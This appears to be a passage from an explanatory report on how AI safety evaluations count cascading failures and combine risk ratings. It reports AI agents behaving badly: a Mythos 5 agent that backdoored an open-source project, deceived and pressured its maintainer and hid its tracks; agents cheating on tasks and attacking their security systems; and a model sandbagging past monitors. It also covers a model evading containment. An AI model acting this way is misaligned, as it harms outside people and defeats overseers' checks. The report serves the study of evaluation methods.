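The average over all runs is 8%, which describes none of the models well. Mythos 5 looks about seven times worse than Sol whether the evaluator counts runs or actions, so the choice hardly affects that comparison. It has more effect on how large the problem appears. UK AISI stresses that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent.

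The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests this is probably what Sol came across. If so, a Mythos run helped cause the only failure recorded against a rival company's model.

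Some of the runs also shared a cause, which was that faulty instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. This doesn't explain every failure, because agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The usual 95% confidence interval for nine failures in 43 runs is about 11% to 35%, but it is probably too narrow here because it assumes the runs are independent.

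UK AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats all the failures as one serious incident and leads with the worst case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43, examines one in depth and covers the other eight separately. It calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations emphasise the worst run, and a reader learns much more from that than from the 8% average.

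Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had graded some milder cases, also in words. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds of behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company considers them "significantly less severe" than other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems. It thus ranks the two groups by severity without claiming to know how many times worse one is than the other.

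Those break-ins show how much a rate can depend on its denominator. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but fewer than 2% of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so most of them are weak evidence of what a model does when it can reach real systems. All four incidents also happened in tests from the same outside partner, after a setup error that left the models online, so the second rate at least partly reflects that partner's tests as well as Claude's behavior.

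### One decision or several

The attack on the open-source project could reasonably be called a single failure. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent decided on the attack and then created an account and approached the maintainer "as a result". On this view, the fake accounts are like the misdirected refund, and one bad decision explains both the code and the pressure.

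After the bank's agent opened the wrong account, it did what would have been right if the account had been the right one. By contrast, the agent in AISI's test faced new choices. When people publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours, so the agent had plenty of time to reconsider.

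Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so a mistaken belief could still link the later actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by correcting the belief and rerunning the rest of the attack. They took a summary of the run from just before the agent submitted its code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

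Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet after about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

So the false belief was not enough to explain the attack. An evaluator who treated all the later actions as one mistake about what was real would be excusing conduct that still occurred when the belief was corrected. The experiment is limited because it relied on simulated tools and the model's own account of its reasoning, but it is much better evidence than guessing from the original transcript. It seems fairest to count one failed run when estimating how often this happens, and to count the attack and the deception as separate failures when judging severity.

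### One incident under several harms

People who maintain public records of AI incidents face the same choice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records the whole UK case, with its 19 actions, as one incident. The database also groups later cases that have the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first report. This avoids counting one fault many times, but a fault that hurts one person in each of a thousand similar cases could appear as a single incident.

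A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies the incidents in this database by harm. According to AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model rates each incident on 13 types of harm, such as financial loss and psychological harm, from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can cause several types, so the counts overlap. If 100 frauds each caused both financial and psychological harm, adding the two categories would give 200 incidents instead of 100.

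The overlap is a problem only if someone adds the categories together. A fraud that takes someone's savings and causes them distress has done two kinds of harm, and merging them would hide one. A bigger weakness for cases like the UK one is that the scale rates the harm an incident caused rather than the harm it could have caused. An attack that a human reviewer happened to stop would presumably rate as negligible for most types of harm, in the same band as incidents with no reported harm of that type. UK AISI considers the margin between failure and success narrow in several of its cases, so ratings of potential harm would be quite different.

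### Finding the first decisive error

To correct a score for a cascade, an evaluator has to know where the cascade began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made a failed run succeed. The researchers collected failed runs from 127 teams of AI agents, marked the decisive errors by hand and tested how well language models could find them. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

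*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having the model imagine correcting a step and predict how the run would have continued. Accuracy at identifying the exact step rose from 16.7% to 47.5% for teams assembled by software, and from 12.1% to 29.3% for a team designed by people. Even at 47.5%, an automatic correction would start from the wrong step more often than not, though newer models may well do better.

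Scoring may need less precision than repair does. If a method traces the failures in the wrong-account run to check 3 when the first failure was at check 2, it still groups four of the five failures correctly, and the corrected score would be off by one mistake. Tracing a failure unrelated to the account to check 2 would be more damaging. Accuracy in identifying the exact step doesn't measure how often methods make that second kind of error.

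Rerunning a corrected task is more reliable, but agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of reruns with the suspected mistake left in, because it sometimes notices the problem, and in 90% with the mistake corrected. Success in a single rerun is then only 1.5 times as likely with the correction as without it. Evaluators therefore need to rerun both versions repeatedly, which is slow when each run takes hours.

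The definition also applies only to failed tasks. An agent that solved its challenge by attacking an outsider would have succeeded, so there would be no decisive error. To use the definition for safety, an evaluator would first have to redefine success as completing the task without causing harm.

### Later steps as chances to stop

Some later failures are worth counting even when doing so looks like double counting. The bank's agent could have compared the customer's address with the one on the account before it sent any money. An agent that checks and stops is safer than one that carries on, but a score based only on the first mistake is the same for both.

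Järviniemi and colleagues measured something close to this by putting eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recording how far each run went along five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. The last column of the table is a rough calculation, from their results, of the chance of stopping at each stage, assuming that chance is the same at all five.

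| Model | Runs that reached delivery | Implied chance of stopping at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 60% |

The stages don't always come in order, since some agents delivered code without first trying to influence a reviewer. But the calculation shows how quickly a modest tendency to stop at each stage compounds. Mythos 5 reached the last stage about nine times as often as Sol, although its implied chance of continuing at each stage was only about one and a half times as high.

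An agent can also stop without having recovered, though. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 reached delivery in any run. When Opus 5.5 didn't proceed, its reasoning was mostly about the limits of the task or the harm, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles, such as trouble setting up an attack. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles, so its 0% score is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

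The newer Claude models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from that. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results.

A count of harmful actions also gives an agent no credit for those it declined to take. According to Risky Bulletin, AISI's technical report describes moments when Mythos 5 pulled back from more extensive hacking, which a list of 19 bad actions can't show.

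Evaluators could instead report two figures, the chance of a first mistake and the chance of recovering from it. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of runs and recovers from 80% of them, while another makes one in 4% of runs and recovers from 25%. The first ends badly in 2% of runs and the second in 3%, so the first is safer even though it makes serious mistakes more often. To measure recovery fairly, an evaluator would have to plant the same mistake in every agent's run, because otherwise recovery would be tested least in the agents that make the fewest mistakes.

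### Partial credit along a chain

A simple success rate can't record the partial failure of an agent that stops halfway through a harmful plan. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measure such failures for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a bill or an email. For each attack, they define a reference path, the series of actions that would carry out the attacker's aim, and measure how far the agent follows it.

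Suppose the path has four actions: the agent reads a bill, looks up the bank balance, adds the attacker as a payee and sends the money. If each action earned equal credit, an agent that stopped before the last one would score 75% for progress, though no money had moved. An evaluator could also raise or lower that figure by splitting one action into two. The actions need severity weights as much as other checks do, and here nearly all the weight belongs on the last action.

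Zhu and Yang avoid the worst of this problem by reporting final success separately. They use progress mainly to build better attacks, since a near miss gives more guidance than a plain failure. On tasks in a simulated workplace chat, their method had an attack success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the strongest automatic alternative they tested. They also warn that a weak agent may look safe only because it can't finish the attacker's task, which could also explain GPT-5.5's zero.

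A progress score is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it measures harm poorly. Someone comparing two agents that never complete an attack would want to know that one usually gets three steps in and the other refuses at the first. Averaging progress with actual success would hide that difference, and many harmless first steps could count for more than one completed theft.

### Agent benchmarks that disagree

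These scoring choices may help explain why agent benchmarks give such different results. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks and found inconsistent assumptions about attackers, incompatible measures and, in some cases, contradictory conclusions about safety. They then ran 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed.

Kendall's W for the benchmarks' four rankings was 0.10 (p = 0.94), on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than chance would predict. A W of 0.10 implies an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. With so few rankings, that is too close to zero to conclude that the benchmarks conflict.

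The disagreement contrasts sharply with the refusal tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined, two of which correlated at 0.89. All four agent benchmarks may still be accurate, because they cover three different risks: obeying harmful requests, following instructions hidden in outside material, and breaking rules to reach a goal. A model can easily refuse harmful requests but follow hidden instructions. If such differences explain the disagreement, the average rank over the four benchmarks would depend mostly on which risks the evaluator happened to include, and a buyer should look at the risk that matches the intended use.

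### A cheating rate averaged over 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker of agents that cheat on ordinary tasks avoids overcounting cascades because it measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated. If an agent cheats once and then tells five lies to cover it up, the run counts as one failure, not six. Averaged over the 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

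Counting by run also ignores how serious the cheating was. An agent that quietly skips a tedious check adds as much to the rate as one that fakes the results of a safety inspection. Gray Swan classifies the whole benchmark under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risk areas. That label reflects where such behaviour might lead rather than how serious each case of cheating is.

The mean also doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating happened in one scenario, its mean of 0.8% would correspond to cheating in 20% of that scenario's runs. For a company whose work resembled that scenario, the agent would cheat far more often than the mean suggests. A higher mean limits how concentrated the cheating can be. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's mean of 18.6% could not come from fewer than five scenarios, even if the model cheated in every run of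 them.

Clustering also affects how well the rate applies to new tasks. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% should carry over well to similar tasks if the model cheats equally often in every scenario. If all the cheating comes from two scenarios, the margin of error for a new set of scenarios is about ±11 points. The evaluator would need more scenarios to reduce it, because running each existing scenario a thousand more times wouldn't help.

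Strong clustering does occur in some of Gray Swan's other data. In one of its public competitions, 4,508 people tried to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8% of their 5.7 million messages succeeded. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, averaging about 133 successful messages each. The other three-quarters never succeeded, so the overall 2.8% understates the success rate of the smaller group a developer has to worry about.

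## Overall ratings for models and companies

Gray Swan's cheating rate covers one kind of behaviour, but a company about to release a model has to weigh very different dangers together, such as help with biological weapons and help with hacking. It can base the overall rating on the worst category or let good scores in some categories offset bad scores in others. People who grade whole companies face the same choice.

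### The highest category decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each category low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. It would release a model only if the level after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that level was high or lower.

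OpenAI set a model's overall risk level to its highest level in any category, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o was low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so OpenAI rated it medium overall. If low counts as 1 and medium as 2, its average would have been 1.25, which rounds to low.

OpenAI argued that a high level in any single category should be enough to trigger action, because abilities in different areas don't improve at the same rate. The release decision depends on the highest level across the four categories, so a model can be released only if every category is medium or lower.

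The evidence behind GPT-4o's medium rating was thin. OpenAI compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were more persuasive in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall. That was enough because the framework defined medium as roughly matching typical human-written content.

GPT-4o's voice received a low rating for persuasion. Its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human audio clips, its conversations shifted them 65% as much as human conversations, and the effects had almost vanished a week later. The higher text rating therefore determined the model's persuasion rating, which in turn determined its overall rating.

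### The 2025 revision

In April 2025 OpenAI cut the four categories to three. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't fit a new definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Without that category, the old rule would have rated GPT-4o low, even though the model was the same.

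OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels because they had made no practical difference to its decisions. It could release a medium model such as GPT-4o as freely as a low one. Of the two remaining levels, High requires safeguards before release and Critical requires them during development too. Each threshold has its own list of safeguards, so OpenAI no longer needs an overall level to decide what to do.

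The levels now describe only what a model can do, whereas under the 2023 framework good safeguards could lower a model's rating from critical to medium. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the old scorecard became a Capabilities Report, and that a separate Safeguards Report covers the protections.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids a problem with Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which lowers a jailbreak's rating as other tools catch up. Rivals' behaviour doesn't affect OpenAI's rating, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

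### Critical ratings in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model it had rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies for the rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal.

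The first condition was stricter in 2023, when it required exploits "across all software projects", which no test could establish. The second condition has hardly changed.

The evidence for Astra's rating is much stronger than it was for GPT-4o's medium rating. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several operating system flaws to gain full control from an ordinary account. Outside testing also supports the rating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both models solved it with their cyber safeguards off.

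The table combines the ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with those for two November models in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the 2023 rule.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | Self-improvement | Highest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | below High | Critical |
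| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High | Critical |

The 2023 rule would hide the only difference between these models, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra may be starting to speed up AI research. Averaging the ratings would be worse. If below High counts as 2, High as 3 and Critical as 4, GPT-6 Astra averages 3, or High. A company that acted on that average would skip the extra safeguards for a Critical model.

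GPT-6.2 Astra's additional High rating, for self-improvement, seems to have little formal effect. Under the April 2025 text, that rating requires only strong security controls, which a High rating in either of the other categories already requires. The self-improvement rating is more useful as an early warning.

A capability level also doesn't measure whether a model behaves better than its predecessor. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Sol never reached Critical, so a reader who saw only the levels would think it was safer in every respect.

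### When one category fixes the verdict

A rule that sets the overall level to the highest category level is sensitive to errors that exaggerate risk. Suppose a model is truly low in four categories, and evaluators have a 10% chance of rating each one a level too high. If the errors are independent, the overall level is too high 34% of the time. If the overall level were the average of the four, each error would raise it by only a quarter of a level.

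The same rule makes missed risks less common. Suppose one of the four categories is truly medium and evaluators have a 10% chance of rating it low. The overall level will be too low about 7% of the time, because an error in another category sometimes raises it. For catastrophic risks, it is reasonable to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer risks.

An overall rating based on the highest level in any category doesn't change when a category is duplicated, if evaluators use the same result for both copies. It therefore avoids the double counting that affects averages.

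Astra's biology rating shows how much judgement can go into a single category. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the results with thresholds from human experts. Astra refuses some dangerous questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
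| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four thresholds on its plain scores and three on the upper bounds. It would be rated High if one pass were enough, but not if it had to pass all four. OpenAI chose High as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies might change the rating.

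The adjustment for refusals looks reasonable on the tacit knowledge test. The test has 60 questions, so a score of 63.3% means 38 correct answers, and the upper bound implies 16 refusals. Astra therefore correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it attempted, or 86%, which is above the threshold. It would fall below the threshold only if the questions it refused were much harder for it than the ones it attempted.

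Under the 2023 rule, a precautionary High rating in biology would give an otherwise harmless model a High rating overall. Separate thresholds limit the burden of such caution mostly to biology, although the stricter security controls protect the whole model.

### Moderate risks that combine

Whether the highest category is the right summary depends on how the categories lead to harm. If they are separate routes to a catastrophe, the highest one is a fair approximation of the total risk when it is much larger than the rest, but an underestimate when several are similar. For example, two independent risks of 5% give a 9.75% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the highest is 5%.

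The rule can rank models in the wrong order if the categories are steps toward the same harm. Suppose a cyberattack requires finding a flaw, deceiving an employee and then working for days without supervision. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each one 30% of the time completes 2.7% of attacks.

| Model | Finds a flaw | Deceives an employee | Works unsupervised | Completes the attack |
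|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Specialist | 90% | 30% | 30% | 8.1% |
| All-rounder | 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% |

The specialist has the highest single ability, but the all-rounder is more than twice as likely to complete the attack. A plain average happens to rank these three models correctly, but it would give 67% to a model that was perfect at two steps and incapable of the third, even though that model could never complete an attack. The geometric mean always ranks models correctly here because the success probabilities of the steps multiply.

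OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were "likely to interact with each other", but the highest-category rule could not account for this. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the structure but raised the concern that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching critical in any category, which it attributed to thresholds that were far too high. Lower thresholds would help, but they would also catch systems that are strong in only one category and less dangerous than a system that is fairly strong in all of them.

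Some companies deal with the problem by building one ability into the definition of another. The Frontier Model Forum reports that cyber thresholds typically cover two cases, a model that helps unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and a model that completes whole attacks by itself. The second case combines hacking skill with autonomy. Meta also has a cyber threshold for widespread economic damage from long-running scams, which depend heavily on persuasion. Since OpenAI has dropped persuasion, similar conduct could affect a Meta model's rating and leave an OpenAI model's unchanged.

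The Forum leaves open how to treat help that adds up across many attackers. A model that makes each of 10,000 novices slightly more dangerous may cause more damage than one that makes a single expert much more dangerous, but only the second would cross a threshold based on what one person can do.

OpenAI's 2025 framework instead uses conditions that link the categories. Besides its tracked categories, it lists "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't track as closely. These include long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, and the ability to undermine safeguards. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires evidence that its safeguards would still hold against these abilities.

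The framework also describes a cascade in which a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the systems that monitor and contain it, which could stop OpenAI from tracking "all other risks". The cyber skills would then increase the risk in every category, though they appear in the ratings only under cybersecurity.

OpenAI defines autonomous replication, one of its research categories, as surviving, resisting shutdown and gaining resources to a severely harmful degree *without* using abilities from the tracked categories. This avoids double counting, but it excludes a model that could replicate only by hacking into servers. OpenAI would have to catch that combination of abilities through its cyber rating.

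Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, could make several ratings wrong at once by hiding a High level in each category. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing when testers instructed it to evade them. Other tests suggest that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol did, so this isn't evidence that it sandbagged on its own. But the finding somewhat weakens the evidence from reassuring results, such as the rating below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this by letting evaluators use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

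### Categories that nobody tests

A category that nobody tests can't raise the highest level, so leaving it out has the same effect as rating it low. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the framework with 24 kinds of risk in an MIT repository and finds that the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of them. Many of the 21 probably can't cause harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind, so the count exaggerates the gap. The paper's more serious point is that the framework doesn't strictly require OpenAI to evaluate any risk and lets the chief executive decide whether evaluations happen.

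OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions, including that it can be measured. That condition makes sense for a system of thresholds, but it can keep a risk out of the ratings because the risk is poorly understood. OpenAI now treats nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, even though it expects nuclear risks to be especially severe.

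The sample scorecard in the 2023 framework had a row for "unknown unknowns", rated low both before and after safeguards. The ratings were only illustrative, but no test could justify a low rating for dangers that nobody has identified. "Not assessed" would be more accurate, and an overall rating could give the highest level along with a list of the categories that were not assessed.

### Green, yellow and red zones

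Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven areas of risk. It assigns models to coloured zones separately for each area, rather than giving each model one overall zone. Green means a model is suitable for routine release, yellow means it needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means it should be suspended.

No model reached red in any area. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, and most were green for self-replication and for deception. Most were yellow for persuasion, the same category that made GPT-4o medium, so most would be yellow overall if each model's overall rating were its worst zone. The overall colour would not show which of them could also copy themselves to other machines.

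For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. A worst-zone rule would need a policy for such cases. Treating "can't rule out" as yellow is cautious, but it means a model can be rated yellow because evidence is lacking. The laboratory assigned no zone for collusion between AI agents.

A later update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, reports five areas separately and includes an average that hides a worrying result. Its cyber benchmark has four scenarios: a single flaw, a network of several computers, a chain of attacks and a target with active defences. The overall scores closely match a mean weighted 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%.

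| Model | Single flaw | Several computers | Chain | Active defences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |

MiniMax-M2.1 ranks last of these three overall, although it is the only one with any success against active defences. The update's text contradicts the table by stating that every model failed to get past such defences. The score of 0.333 may reflect one success in three tasks, so it is weak evidence of a general ability. But an evaluator checking whether a model has crossed a red line should look first at that success, which the overall score doesn't show.

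### Grades for whole companies

Averages are more common for companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies in several domains, including existential safety, and combines the grades. The overall grade can be far above the lowest one. Suppose six domains count equally, and a company gets a B in five of them and an F in existential safety. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the company's average is 2.5, halfway between a B and a C, whereas a rule that used the lowest domain grade would give it an F.

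The average also gives the company little reason to fix the failure first. Raising its existential safety grade from F to D would add one-sixth of a point to the average, the same as raising a B to an A in another domain. The second may be much easier, particularly if it only involves publishing more documents.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written safety policies in much more detail. Its criteria come from high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and it gives 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. The median company scored 18%. The "peer ceiling", based on the highest scores any company achieved across the criteria, was 54%.

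If the ceiling takes the best score on each criterion, it combines the strengths of different companies and describes no real one. It is still a useful target because at least one company has already put each part of it in writing. But these scores measure promises, so a company can score well on a policy it doesn't follow.

The median is 18%, so a rule based on the worst criterion would probably give almost every company a score near zero. Such scores would not separate careful companies from careless ones or reward a company for improving. That is a good reason to rank companies by an average. The evaluators also publish a quotation and their reasoning with each of the 780 scores, so a regulator who considers one criterion essential can check it directly and ignore the average.
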